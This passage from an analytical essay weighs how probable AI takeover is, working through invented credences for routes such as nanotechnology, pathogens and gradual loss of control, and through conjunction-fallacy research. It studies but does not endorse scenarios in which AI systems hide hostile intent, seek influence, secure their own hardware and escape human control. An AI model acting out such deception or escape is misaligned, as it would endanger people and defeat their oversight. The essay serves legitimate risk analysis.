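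Soares anticipated the objection that the requirements on his list tend to be met or missed together. He agreed, and attributed this to humanity's general competence. He said that adding more requirements can't push the chance of survival below the chance that people turn out to be much more competent than he expects. But his list does little to support a claim about capability, because nearly every item is a way for people to fail at making AI safe, and he assumes that an unsafe system would win.

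Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) deals with capability more directly and gives alternatives for each stage of a catastrophe. An AI might become powerful by suddenly improving itself, or people might gradually hand power to AI systems. An AI might escape from its developers, or they might release it because that is profitable. Skill at hacking, biology or manipulating people might make it dangerous even if it isn't superintelligent in every way.

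Alternative ways through a stage make a catastrophe more likely, but every stage still has to happen. Suppose a catastrophe needs two stages, and each stage can happen in two independent ways, each with a probability of 0.4. The chance of getting through one stage is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, and the chance of getting through both is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.41. With only one way through each stage, it would be 0.16. But a reader who saw four ways for things to go wrong might expect a figure well above 0.41.

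The same arithmetic applies to the takeover methods. The earlier invented credences for nanotechnology gave a floor of 0.18. Suppose the same reader considers a pathogen combined with robots. She gives 0.95 to its being physically possible, 0.5 to the system being able to work it out, 0.4 to the system carrying it out before anybody stops it, and 0.4 to its being enough for a takeover. These multiply to 0.076. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

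1 − (0.82 × 0.924) ≈ 0.24.

But the methods are unlikely to be independent, because both might need slow experiments that people would notice. Suppose there is one chance in four that a superintelligence can do without such experiments, and that both methods fail if it can't. To keep the same floors overall, nanotechnology must work with a probability of 0.72 when experiments are unnecessary, and the pathogen with a probability of 0.304. The chance that at least one works is then

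0.25 × (1 − 0.28 × 0.696) ≈ 0.20.

The drop from 0.24 to 0.20 is small because there are only two routes. Ten independent routes with a floor of 0.18 each would combine to about 0.86. If all ten depend on the system doing without slow experiments, the total cannot exceed 0.25, and adding more routes with the same dependence would not raise that limit.

A long list of methods is therefore much weaker evidence than its length suggests, unless the methods would fail for different reasons. One reader of Soares made a similar point about perpetual motion machines. Anyone can list ways a particular machine might break down, but people are confident that none will ever work because a law of physics rules out every design. A single fact about experiments or human vigilance could likewise rule out a whole list of takeover methods.

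The estimates can also share a cause. AI Impacts suggests that someone who gives suspiciously similar answers to several gloomy questions may be reporting their overall pessimism each time instead of considering each question separately. A disjunctive calculation that used ten such answers would count the same pessimism ten times. Optimists can make the same mistake.

### Takeover by ordinary means

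The list is stronger if it includes methods that need no new science. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes one in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He first gives the usual case based on superintelligence, then argues that AI systems could win even if each were only about as capable as a skilled human.

Karnofsky's argument relies on the number of AIs. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using the estimates available to him, he calculated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies, break into computer systems and set up data centres that people couldn't easily reach or shut down. Karnofsky compares them to a rival population with human skills, and says people would be right to worry about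 it even if none of its members were a genius.

The cheaper the AI was to train, the fewer copies its owner could run. The copies would also have to cooperate, and they would start out on machines that the owner could turn off. Karnofsky's scenario works only if they can secure hardware of their own before people realise there is a conflict.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how people could lose control to AI without a surprise attack. In the first part of his account, people use AI to pursue goals they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, because what they really want is harder to measure. AI systems get better at improving the numbers until people can no longer understand or steer what is happening. In the second part, some AI systems come to seek influence and behave well as long as doing so brings them more of it. Then a war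 or natural disaster sets off a chain of failures among automated systems, and people can't regain control.

These accounts avoid the objections of chemists and virologists because the AI doesn't have to develop an exotic machine or a new disease. They also fail for different reasons than routes that use nanotechnology or pathogens. In the last calculation, adding a route with a floor of 0.1 that didn't depend on experiments would raise the total from 0.20 to about 0.28, while adding any number of routes that did depend on experiments could raise it to no more than 0.25.

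As with the earlier example of fraud and blackmail, the writer has to defend political claims instead of scientific ones. Christiano's scenario requires companies and governments to keep handing over decisions as the warning signs accumulate, and Karnofsky's requires huge numbers of AI systems to be in use before the danger is acute. Both processes could take years, and people might change course. The conclusion is also weaker, because a gradual loss of control gives little support to Yudkowsky's claim that developers must get a dangerous system right on the first critical try, and none to the idea that everybody might die in the same second. In the first part of Christiano's account, it isn't clear that any AI system has taken over, since people may have lost control without any one system gaining it.

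### The charge that nobody can test the argument

All three approaches let a writer drop any particular example and keep the conclusion. This can look like a trick to a critic who spends months showing that diamondoid bacteria or the pathogen won't work, and is then told that the example was only an illustration. If the case for takeover still holds when every example fails, the critic may reasonably ask what could count as evidence against it.

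Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, and they open the essay by acknowledging that critics think their work will destroy the world. They mainly criticize the book's theory of motives, which holds that AI trained by current methods will end up with alien preferences. They argue that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligences but none about earlier systems. They don't demand evidence from an existing unfriendly superintelligence.

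They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. No amount of friendly behaviour would rule this out, but the suspicion is unreasonable without specific evidence. The equivalent complaint about takeover would be that a superintelligence can always have one more secret plan.

One commenter on the essay replied that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable, so a lack of evidence from weaker ones proves little, and that a sound logical argument is worth something even without experiments. This is true, but the abstract argument for takeover needs more than logic, because whether a winning plan exists from a weak starting position is a question of fact.

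A claim about a result can be testable even if it leaves the method open. Refuting every line of play that anyone proposes would not refute the claim that a chess engine will beat you, but a sceptic can test that claim in an afternoon by playing the engine. Takeover is different because the decisive test would be a real attempt, and if the claim is true, nobody would be in a position to use the result.

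People can still test parts of the argument safely, and in chess they already have. After titotal's experiment in 2023, some readers argued that Stockfish was a poor guide because nobody had built it to exploit weaker players, and one wondered whether an engine trained to do so could work. Sceptics could check this specific objection, and engines later built to play at odds supported it.

Barnett and colleagues suggest a way to extend such tests beyond chess, though they use it to argue for a different conclusion. They describe a continuum from systems with no power to systems that could take over the world, and place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since it would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer anybody. If AI systems pass through the middle of that range, people will be able to see how large a disadvantage a given amount of ability can overcome in open-ended contests such as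 business competition, war games or the defence of computer networks. The abstract argument would be much harder to dismiss if AI systems won from worse and worse positions as their abilities grew, but there would be serious doubt about it if systems that clearly outclass human experts kept losing from slightly weaker positions.

A writer who would treat neither result as relevant can fairly be accused of making an unfalsifiable argument. So can a sceptic who is sure that people would always find a way to switch the system off, and who answers every scenario in which people fail to do so by thinking of one more precaution.

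## Does the case for risk depend on the examples?

When a critic shows that a takeover example probably wouldn't work, defenders of the case for risk often reply that the example isn't load-bearing. A detail in an argument is load-bearing if learning that it is wrong would noticeably lower a reasonable person's credence in the conclusion. The larger the drop, the more the conclusion depends on that detail.

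The invented credences from the earlier calculations show how to measure this. A reader considered nanotechnology, a pathogen combined with robots, and one route that needs no new science. Their separate floors were 18%, 7.6% and 10%. Together they gave her a floor of about 28% for her credence that a superintelligence could take over. (Independent routes would have given more, but she assumed that the nanotechnology and the pathogen would both fail if the AI couldn't do without slow experiments.) If she then learns that the nanotechnology is physically impossible, and leaves her figures for the other two routes as they were, they give

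1 − (0.924 × 0.9) ≈ 0.17.

The floor has dropped by 11 percentage points, but her actual credence may drop by much less. If she was already at 70% because of a general argument about intelligence, she might lose only a point or two.

Now suppose the conclusion is that an AI could kill everyone at once with no visible preparation. Of her three routes, only nanotechnology allows this, because the pathogen route needs an army of robots and the third route takes years. Her floor for this conclusion was therefore at most the 18% for nanotechnology alone, and without nanotechnology the floor is zero. So whether the argument depends on nanotechnology varies with the conclusion.

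### What the critics reject

Some people dismiss AI risk as a whole because of the nanotechnology example. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* reports that Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of the effective altruism movement, cited the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to do so, calling it "patently ridiculous". titotal found no scientific paper that used the phrase, traced it to a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky, and warned that people who look it up will assume Yudkowsky is making things up. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom titotal also cites, takes AI risk seriously even though he lists diamondoid bacteria among the ideas that made it feel unreal to him. The strange name is not evidence about whether the machines are chemically possible, and even if they are impossible, Torres's conclusion follows only if the case for AI risk needs them.

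titotal's own claim is much narrower. One reader complained that the post presented itself as a response to worries about AI and then hardly discussed them. titotal answered that it was never meant to debunk AI risk as a whole, only to investigate one method that Yudkowsky had proposed.

*The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for The Spectator, calls the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi", poor technical analysis and worse geopolitics. The science fiction includes the story of Sable and its cancer-causing virus. Ball's more serious complaint is that the book skips over how anyone would get from current AI to a system like Sable, why safeguards would inevitably fail, and why people would necessarily die. That objection would be just as strong if Yudkowsky and Soares replaced the virus with a better weapon or wrote the story much better.

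Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of the same book, writes that "Details matter". She mentions the nanotechnology only in passing, as a "Yudkowsky classic". The details she means are that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it, that the danger will come from a single AI which no other system can monitor or counter, and that this AI will improve its own code so well that its hardware will hardly limit it. She argues that the book's policies follow from these beliefs. One of those policies would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. People who expect several AIs to improve gradually tend to want different policies.

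Yudkowsky said in response to an earlier version of the review that he doesn't think his arguments depend on a fast jump. Collier disagrees. Without a jump, she finds it very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. She seems right about this, since people who encounter a series of systems, each slightly more capable than the last, have some chance to learn from their mistakes. But she also says that most AI safety advocates, including many who doubt the jump, think a superintelligence would be capable of world domination. The case for near-certain doom therefore depends on the jump, while the case that a superintelligence could take over depends on it much less.

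### Takeover without warning

Several of titotal's readers thought that the case for AI risk didn't depend on nanotechnology. One said that this seemed obviously true and that Yudkowsky frequently says it himself. Another pointed out that an AI clever enough to be dangerous won't openly betray people until it can keep its own hardware running, and that it could reach that point in many ways. For example, a society might fill its homes and factories with robots, and a hidden AI might hack them all at once. The commenter who had proposed the billion-year design team considered nanotechnology mostly unimportant because they expected weaker AIs to make humanity obsolete before anybody built a system capable of inventing it.

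Another reader replied that one version of the story depends on nanotechnology. In that version, AI kills all humans with no warning or signs of preparation, and it quickly builds itself more computing hardware without maintaining a global supply chain. The reader thought an AI could probably build hardware this way if self-replicating nanofactories are possible and the first one doesn't need a long series of slow, expensive experiments, but that this was unlikely otherwise. The reader added that human civilisation could still be vulnerable in other ways.

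These positions are compatible, because the people who call nanotechnology unnecessary are mostly defending the claim that a takeover is possible. The robot scenario supports that claim, but not the claim that a takeover could come without warning, since people would have spent years watching the robots arrive. They might misunderstand what they saw, as people do in *AI 2027*, but they would still have a chance to understand it correctly.

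The chance of catching a takeover attempt affects how many tries developers get. A takeover without warning is the clearest case for Yudkowsky's claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try. If an AI must first build mines, power stations and chip factories, people may catch an earlier system trying to take over, and survive to build the next one differently.

### Doing without human industry

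A third conclusion is that an AI could soon manage without human industry. The nanotechnology example supports this directly, but other technologies might too. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a forum post by someone who expects AI to replace industrial civilisation quickly, describes two such technologies.

The first combines living cells with ordinary machinery. Humans grow from single cells and build power stations, so biology can produce things that make large machines. The post suggests that an AI could design a species whose DNA stores the plans for a nuclear power station or a chip factory. One gram of DNA can hold about 215 petabytes of data. The second is a robot factory that can build another robot factory. The post calls this obviously possible and cites Carl Feynman's estimate that such a factory could double in about five weeks.

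With a doubling time of five weeks, one factory becomes about 1,350 in a year and 1.8 million in two. At the one-year doubling time in *AI 2027*, reaching 1.8 million takes almost 21 years. One commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* guessed that an ordinary machine shop would need around five years to reproduce its own contents, excluding electronics and other things it can't make. The commenter asked why anyone should expect a sudden leap to a machine that copies itself faster than the whole economy grows, when there could be a long intermediate stage in which machines make most of their own parts and the rest are bought. The post gives no good answer. It makes a strong case that an AI could eventually manage without people, but its case that this could happen soon is weak.

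Another commenter, who had followed research on diamond mechanosynthesis since the 1990s and thought its critics had been right, argued that engineered biology suits physics at the molecular scale but offers no obvious way to build GPUs. Robot factories would probably work, in this commenter's view, but almost everybody would notice them. An AI that needed them would therefore behave perfectly for years, befriend everyone and tell investors and governments how wonderful robot factories could be. People would find out whether the AI was safe only once the factories could run without humans. The commenter thought that if the AI was only slightly superhuman and had nothing better than robot factories, humanity "might get two or three shots at alignment".

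The doubling time also affects which laws are worth passing. One of titotal's readers imagined several power blocs that could all build AI, most of which restrict it. Suppose there are ten with equal resources and nine restrict it. An AI in the tenth starts with a tenth of the world's resources and needs a little over three doublings to make up the difference. The nine blocs' restrictions therefore delay it by less than a month if its industry doubles every week, but by more than three years if it doubles every year, which may be long enough to take other measures.

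Other readers in that discussion recommended different policies depending on how fast a takeover would happen. For one too fast to control, they suggested pausing AI development beforehand. If a rogue AI joined forces with a dictator and gained power over several years, they thought other countries should build weapons to match. If humans slowly became irrelevant, they wanted people to have AI assistants they could trust and enough intelligence of their own to check the assistants' work. These policies can conflict, since a country that has paused AI development will find it harder to win an arms race. A voter who has heard only that AI might take over can't tell which policy to support, so even people who think nanotechnology is irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous have a reason to care whether it works.

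### The ship and the saboteur

Under titotal's post, the longest argument about whether the case for risk depends on its examples began when someone said that killing everything doesn't require diamondoid technology, because highly engineered bacteria could do it. A commenter replied that people should notice when the mechanism behind a claim changes because the original one turned out not to work, and should become at least somewhat less confident in the claim.

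The commenter illustrated this with a story. Alice says ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, an expert on steel and heat, explains why the boilers are fine. Alice then says the ship will still sink, because it will hit a sandbar. The commenter accepted that she could be right, but thought listeners should trust her prediction less than before, particularly if she has founded a group that warns people about the ship.

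Someone objected that the original theory was that someone would sabotage the ship. An exploding boiler was one possible answer when people kept asking how, but it was never the reason for expecting the ship to sink. The reply was that this makes no difference. If Alice says that a lone saboteur will sink the ship, and always answers "by exploding the boiler" when asked how, then learning that he can't explode the boiler is still some evidence that he is less dangerous than she thought.

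Another commenter answered with a parody. The saboteur is now MacGyver, a television hero who improvises devices from whatever he finds, and Alice has published a 43-point list called "MacGyver Ruin". Her second point copies Yudkowsky's wording, with boilers in place of nanotechnology. Bob replies with a long post whose conclusion copies titotal's. He grants that a saboteur would make an explosion more likely but expects practical difficulties, such as the other guard. The commenter said that Bob's post made an explosion seem less likely but didn't "measurably" change the probability that the ship would sink, because the boiler was just a concrete example.

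The next commenter made the best argument in the exchange. Suppose the people who fear MacGyver offer ten plausible ways he could sink the ship, chosen because they are the clearest. If all ten turned out not to work, a listener should surely become less confident that he could sink it, so learning that one doesn't work should lower that confidence by some smaller amount. The commenter also imagined a world in which these people refuse to give any examples and insist that his skill at improvising is enough. Most listeners would be less worried in that world, so they should become a little less worried as each example fails.

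The parody's author explained that "measurably" was literal. If the credence was 56.4% before Bob's post, it was still 56.4% afterwards, and only a change of at least 0.1 percentage points would count. The author then asked how large a change the others had in mind, and nobody gave a number.

The sabotage reply is a good one. MacGyver's methods all depend on the same clever man, who can switch to another if one fails, while Alice's sandbar has nothing to do with her boilers. Yudkowsky already wrote in a 2006 draft that an AI would switch methods, so he didn't invent the idea to rescue his example. But switching helps only if another method works, and a failed example is evidence about whether one does. If the homeowner from the earlier burglary example finds a steel bar across her kitchen window, a burglar could still try the other windows, but the bar suggests that a previous owner cared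 about security and may have barred those as well.

### How much one failure should count

A calculation with invented numbers can answer the question posed in the parody. Suppose a reader thinks workable takeover routes are equally likely to be common or rare. A proposed route has a 20% chance of working if they are common and a 5% chance if they are rare.

To see what she should conclude from a test, imagine 1,000 possible worlds. Routes are common in 500 of them, and the proposed route works in 100 of those and fails in 400. In the other 500, it works in 25 and fails in 475. If she learns that the route fails, she must be in one of the 875 worlds where it does, and routes are common in 400 of those:

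400 ÷ 875 ≈ 0.46.

Her credence that workable routes are common has fallen from 50% to about 46%. If she learns instead that the route works, she is in one of 125 worlds. Workable routes are common in 100 of them, so her credence rises to 80%.

Ten failures have a much larger effect. If the routes succeed or fail independently once we know whether workable ones are common, the probability that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 in the first case and 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599 in the second. Her credence falls to

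0.107 ÷ (0.107 + 0.599) ≈ 0.15.

Her credence falls with each failure, by about 4 percentage points for the first and a little over 2 for the tenth. It can't fall from 50% to 15% unless some of the ten failures lower it, and if the examples are alike, the first must lower it too.

Suppose a superintelligence has a 0.9 probability of finding a way to win other than the routes already tested if workable routes are common, and a 0.3 probability if they are rare.

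| What the reader learns | Credence that workable routes are common | Credence that the AI has some other way to win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 50% | 60% |
| One route fails | 46% | 57% |
| Ten routes fail | 15% | 39% |
| One route works | 80% | 78% |

So one failed example should make her slightly less confident even in methods that nobody has mentioned. With these numbers, the commenters who wanted a small drop were right, and so was the author of the parody to think that it would be small. (If one route works, the last column hardly matters, because the AI already has a way to win.)

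A reader also can't treat successes as evidence and ignore failures. Before the test, she gives the route a 12.5% chance of working. Her expected credence after the test is therefore

0.125 × 0.80 + 0.875 × 0.457 ≈ 0.50,

which is where she started. If she would become more worried on learning that an example works, she has to become less worried on learning that it doesn't. The second change is smaller only because she expected the example to fail.

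A reasonable person could stay at about 56.4% after the example fails if they never expected it to work, or if they were already almost certain that workable routes are common. In the first case, suppose the example had one chance in 500 of working when routes are common, and one in 2,000 when they are rare. Its failure would then move 56.4% by less than 0.1 points. But the example would have given very little support, and Alice shouldn't have said, as Yudkowsky does of nanotechnology, that it was sufficient to carry the point. In the second case, a failure would lower the person's confidence that routes are common from 99% to only 98.8%, and the rest of their doubt about the ship could concern something else, such as whether MacGyver wants to sink it. They must have some other reason to be so sure, and a critic should ask for that reason instead of testing more boilers.

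The 15% figure depends heavily on assuming that the ten routes are independent. If all ten required an AI to predict chemistry without experiments, and it couldn't, then refuting them all would be closer to one failure than to ten. A shared weakness like this limits how much a long list of routes can raise credence, and how much refuting the list can lower it. But if critics could show that no system can predict chemistry without experiments, credence should fall a lot, because this would also rule out many routes that nobody has thought of.

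### Refutations that apply only to humans

The calculation assumed that the reader learned for certain that the route wouldn't work for a superintelligence, but titotal's evidence is weaker than that. Much of it concerns problems that a small number of human researchers had, and the 60-year estimate assumes the current pace of research.

Suppose that researchers like these had a 90% chance of failing even if a superintelligence could succeed, and were certain to fail if it couldn't. Then even if the reader accepts the whole history of diamond mechanosynthesis, the researchers' failure lowers her credence in this route only from 12.5% to about 11.4%, and her credence that workable routes are common only from 50% to 49.6%.

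One commenter under titotal's post proposed a chess version of the ship story. Suppose somebody predicts that MacGyver will win from a certain position with a particular sequence of ten moves, tries to demonstrate this, and loses. The loss shows little about a stronger player if the person forgot a move or misjudged a reply, but if the opponent had an answer that defeats the whole sequence, MacGyver can't win that way either.

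Objections based on physics are of the second kind. The reader who had complained about titotal's framing said it would be persuasive, for example, to prove that building the machines takes more energy than they could store. Such a limit would apply to a superintelligence as much as to people. No one has proved one for nanotechnology in general. Some of the chemical objections, such as bhauth's claim that enzymes can't attach the fourth bond of a carbon atom in diamond, come closer to this standard than Moriarty's trouble with microscope tips. But they rule out only one way of building the machines.

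### Chosen and withheld examples

Advocates don't choose their examples at random, so a failure can count for more than the calculation suggests. Suppose an advocate considers ten routes before publishing one. If she can tell exactly which would work, she will publish a working route whenever there is one. Learning that hers fails is then as informative as learning that all ten fail, and the reader's credence should drop from 50% to 15%. If the advocate has no idea which would work, her example is no better than a random one, and the credence should drop to 46%. Real advocates are somewhere in between. (A good judge's success counts for less than a random one, raising the credence to 69% instead of 80%, because she can often find a working route even if they are rare.)

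It therefore matters why an advocate chose an example. Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology because he thought published analysis had established what it could do, which is a reason to expect it to be one of his stronger examples. He also kept returning to it from 2006 until at least 2022, which suggests he didn't have a better one. But one of titotal's readers thought Yudkowsky's interest in nanotechnology came mostly from what he read when he was young. If that's right, the failure of the example would be weaker evidence about other routes. The Sable story is also weaker evidence, since Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose it partly because it was easy to write.

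An advocate may also have a stronger example and refuse to publish it because somebody might use it. Suppose she publishes only routes she considers poor, each with a 4% chance of working if workable routes are common and a 1% chance if they are rare. If one fails, the reader's credence that workable routes are common falls only from 50% to 49%. But an advocate with no better example can also claim to be withholding one. A commenter on titotal's post wrote that explaining which engineered bacteria could be dangerous would itself be dangerous. Someone replied that they knew a way to stop any engineered bacteria but couldn't explain it for the same reason.

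Another commenter warned that if advocates share their best arguments only with a few people, the field will increasingly select for people willing to take such arguments on trust. The commenter suggested that both sides could agree on a sceptic with relevant expertise to examine the arguments in private, perhaps under a non-disclosure agreement. A report from the sceptic that the withheld example looked sound would be evidence, though it would be hard to find someone both sides trusted.

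Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, counts this reluctance to share detailed scenarios among three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue about the risk in the usual way. Another is that a strong enough argument would probably lead people to prevent the catastrophe it describes. An example can therefore fail because people acted on it. If every laboratory began checking its orders for custom molecules because of Yudkowsky's story, the mail-order step might stop working, and a critic could correctly say that the plan was no longer feasible. That would be somewhat reassuring, because it would show that people respond to warnings. But it would be poor evidence about whether workable routes are common, since this one would have worked until someone described it.

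Nielsen considers the most serious paradox to be that any route people can now describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to discover. If someone found a route that clearly worked, critics could reply that the danger comes from people having that knowledge and has little to do with superintelligence. If every describable route failed, defenders could reply that a superintelligence would use one that people can't describe. The defenders' reply is reasonable up to a point. The calculation treats all routes as a single group, but routes that only a superintelligence could find may work more often than those that humans think of. A reader who believes this should lower her credence by less than the table indicates when a human example fails, and raise it by less when one succeeds.

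## The conjunction fallacy and why detail persuades

The calculations so far describe a reader who updates her credences correctly. Real readers often judge a detailed account more probable than a general claim that includes it, which makes takeover stories more convincing. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy because it breaks the conjunction rule.

### Linda

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, reported the best-known example of the conjunction fallacy. They described a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

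Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be more probable than the shorter one. But 89% of 88 students with no background in statistics ranked the longer one higher. So did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics.

Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they call "increasingly desperate" ways of getting people to avoid the mistake. When 142 students saw only the two statements, 85% still chose the feminist bank teller. When the shorter statement said that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, 57% of 75 students still rated it less probable. When 60 students were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the worse bet. The lowest error rate, 36%, came from 64 graduate students who had taken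 several statistics courses and who rated the two statements on a scale.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the fallacy to representativeness, the habit of judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles what we have in mind. Linda doesn't sound like a bank teller, and making the bank teller a feminist improves the match. It also reduces the number of women who fit, but people judging by resemblance overlook that. A separate group ranked the statements by how much Linda resembled a typical member of each category, and their average ranking was almost identical to the ranking by probability (a correlation of 0.98). When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called Linda only a 31-year-old woman, almost everybody obeyed the conjunction rule.

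Expert knowledge of the subject didn't help either. Practising doctors considered cases such as a patient with a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked having both the common and the rare symptom as more likely than having the rare one.

### Floods and invasions

Takeover stories are more like forecasts than like descriptions of a person, and Tversky and Kahneman tested forecasts too. In April 1982 they gave 245 students at the University of British Columbia questions about the following year. For one question, half the students estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The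 average estimates were 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for the flood with the earthquake. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they affect an ordinary average.)

That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47%, more than three times as high, for a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a suspension.

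Tversky and Kahneman think a plausible cause misleads people because it's easier to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred than how likely both are to occur. The first probability is higher, and it pulls up people's estimate of the second. A reader of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story could easily make the same mistake. An AI with machines that copied themselves using sunlight and air would very probably win. To get the probability of the whole story, she still has to multiply by the chance that an AI builds such machines.

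Yudkowsky himself wrote about these experiments in *Conjunction Fallacy*. He points out that each group saw only one version of the question, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean a suspension without an invasion. He draws the moral that extra detail can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable, and invites readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. (Item 2 of *AGI Ruin*, which he wrote years later, would give them plenty to count.)

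But because each forecaster saw only one version, none of them broke the conjunction rule. Those who read about Poland may have learned that an invasion was one way for relations to collapse. Someone who had overlooked this and started at 0.14% might reasonably have moved to about 0.6% by adding the 0.47% for the new route. Tversky and Kahneman didn't ask the group that read about Poland for the probability of a suspension alone, so we can't tell from the result whether a forecaster learned about a route or made an error.

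Two of their other results fit the idea that people were learning. The effect was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, where estimates were 0.36% when the question included a dramatic rise in oil prices and 0.22% when it didn't. Tversky and Kahneman speculate that anyone who imagines such a fall already thinks of prices. In questions about crimes, mentioning a motive raised estimates most reliably when people wouldn't have thought of the motive themselves. But learning can't explain the Linda results. Anyone who has read both statements knows about feminist bank tellers, and should count them when judging the probability that Linda is a bank teller.

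Tversky and Kahneman see some uses for scenarios, which they say can stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible, or "set bounds on judged probabilities". They object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating a probability, because a chain of likely steps makes a better story than an outcome that can happen in many separate, unlikely ways. They also warn against assuming that people's estimates respect the bounds. Someone who gives a probability of 3% to "an AI takes over" and 5% to "an AI takes over using a pathogen" has contradicted herself, and she could fix this by raising the first number or lowering the second. A writer who tells her that a takeover must be at least 5% likely has assumed that her estimate for the pathogen story was the sound one.

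### What people mean by "probable"

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the supposed errors in this research don't violate probability theory. One reason is that, according to some statisticians, probability applies only to repeated events, so there is no correct probability that one particular woman is a bank teller. A takeover would also be a single event, so anyone who accepts this objection has to give up both lower bounds on the probability of a takeover and the complaint that takeover stories distort such probabilities.

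A more useful objection concerns the word "probable". In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999), 18 students in Munich answered the Linda question, and 15 made the usual choice. The students then explained "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know the word. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical. Most of the others were words such as "possibility" or "conceivability", or referred to how well Linda's character matched her activities. Hertwig and Gigerenzer consider this nonmathematical reading sensible, because people assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason, and Linda's biography would be pointless if the question were only about which category contains the other. If "probable" means something like "plausible", the feminist bank teller is a fair answer.

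Hertwig and Gigerenzer also told participants that 200 women fit Linda's description, and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. None of 20 people broke the conjunction rule in one study, and only 3 of 23 did in the next. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar improvement in 1983, and thought that specifying a number of people helps us see that one group lies inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested this explanation by keeping the 200 women, saying that Linda was one of them chosen at random, and asking for the "probability" that she was a bank teller. 16 of 24 people then broke the rule, which suggests that the word "probability" was causing many of the errors.

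Tversky and Kahneman had already run an experiment that avoided the word. Students could win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does, but 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that the players may have thought only the number of reds and greens mattered, which would make the longer sequence the better bet. That could explain the die result, but not why more than half of the students who bet on Linda also made the worse bet.

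Misunderstanding of the word "probable" therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the Linda result. It explains the Istanbul result less well, since professional forecasters choosing from a list of percentages probably knew what a probability was. It could apply to ordinary readers of takeover stories, who may say that a story sounds quite likely when they only mean that it is coherent.

### An experiment designed by both sides

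Hertwig also suspected that participants had misread the word "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests include friends who aren't colleagues, so "bank tellers and feminists" could include feminists who aren't bank tellers. Kahneman doubted that participants read it this way. The two agreed to test the question in joint experiments, and a third psychologist, Barbara Mellers, acted as arbiter and collected the data.

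Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, asked students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description, and gave different groups different descriptions. Hertwig had proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", which is clumsy but hard to misread, and predicted that it would remove the effect. Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. The table gives the average estimates from three experiments, which differed in how many unrelated descriptions (such as "high school teachers") each student also judged.

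| Description of the people | One unrelated description | None | Five, which students ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

With the ordinary "and", students always gave the narrower group a higher number. With the clearer wording, they did so only if they also judged unrelated descriptions. None of the three psychologists had expected this. Kahneman suggested that comparing descriptions encourages people to judge by resemblance, while they read a single description more carefully. Hertwig pointed out that the unrelated descriptions had mainly lowered the estimate for bank tellers, so an experimenter's choice of descriptions could make the effect appear or disappear. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one factor, and Kahneman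 accepted that people sometimes overcome representativeness.

In 2021, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated and extended the study with 1,032 participants in a preregistered paper, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the effect for Linda but not for James, a second character from the 2001 experiments, and found no support for the theory that an ambiguous "and" causes it. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson had reached a similar conclusion in 2004 by checking how participants understood "and". Most understood it correctly, and many of those still made the mistake.

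The effect is real, but its size depends on the character described and on what else people are judging, so we can't apply a percentage from the Linda experiments to readers of *AGI Ruin*.

### Support and trust

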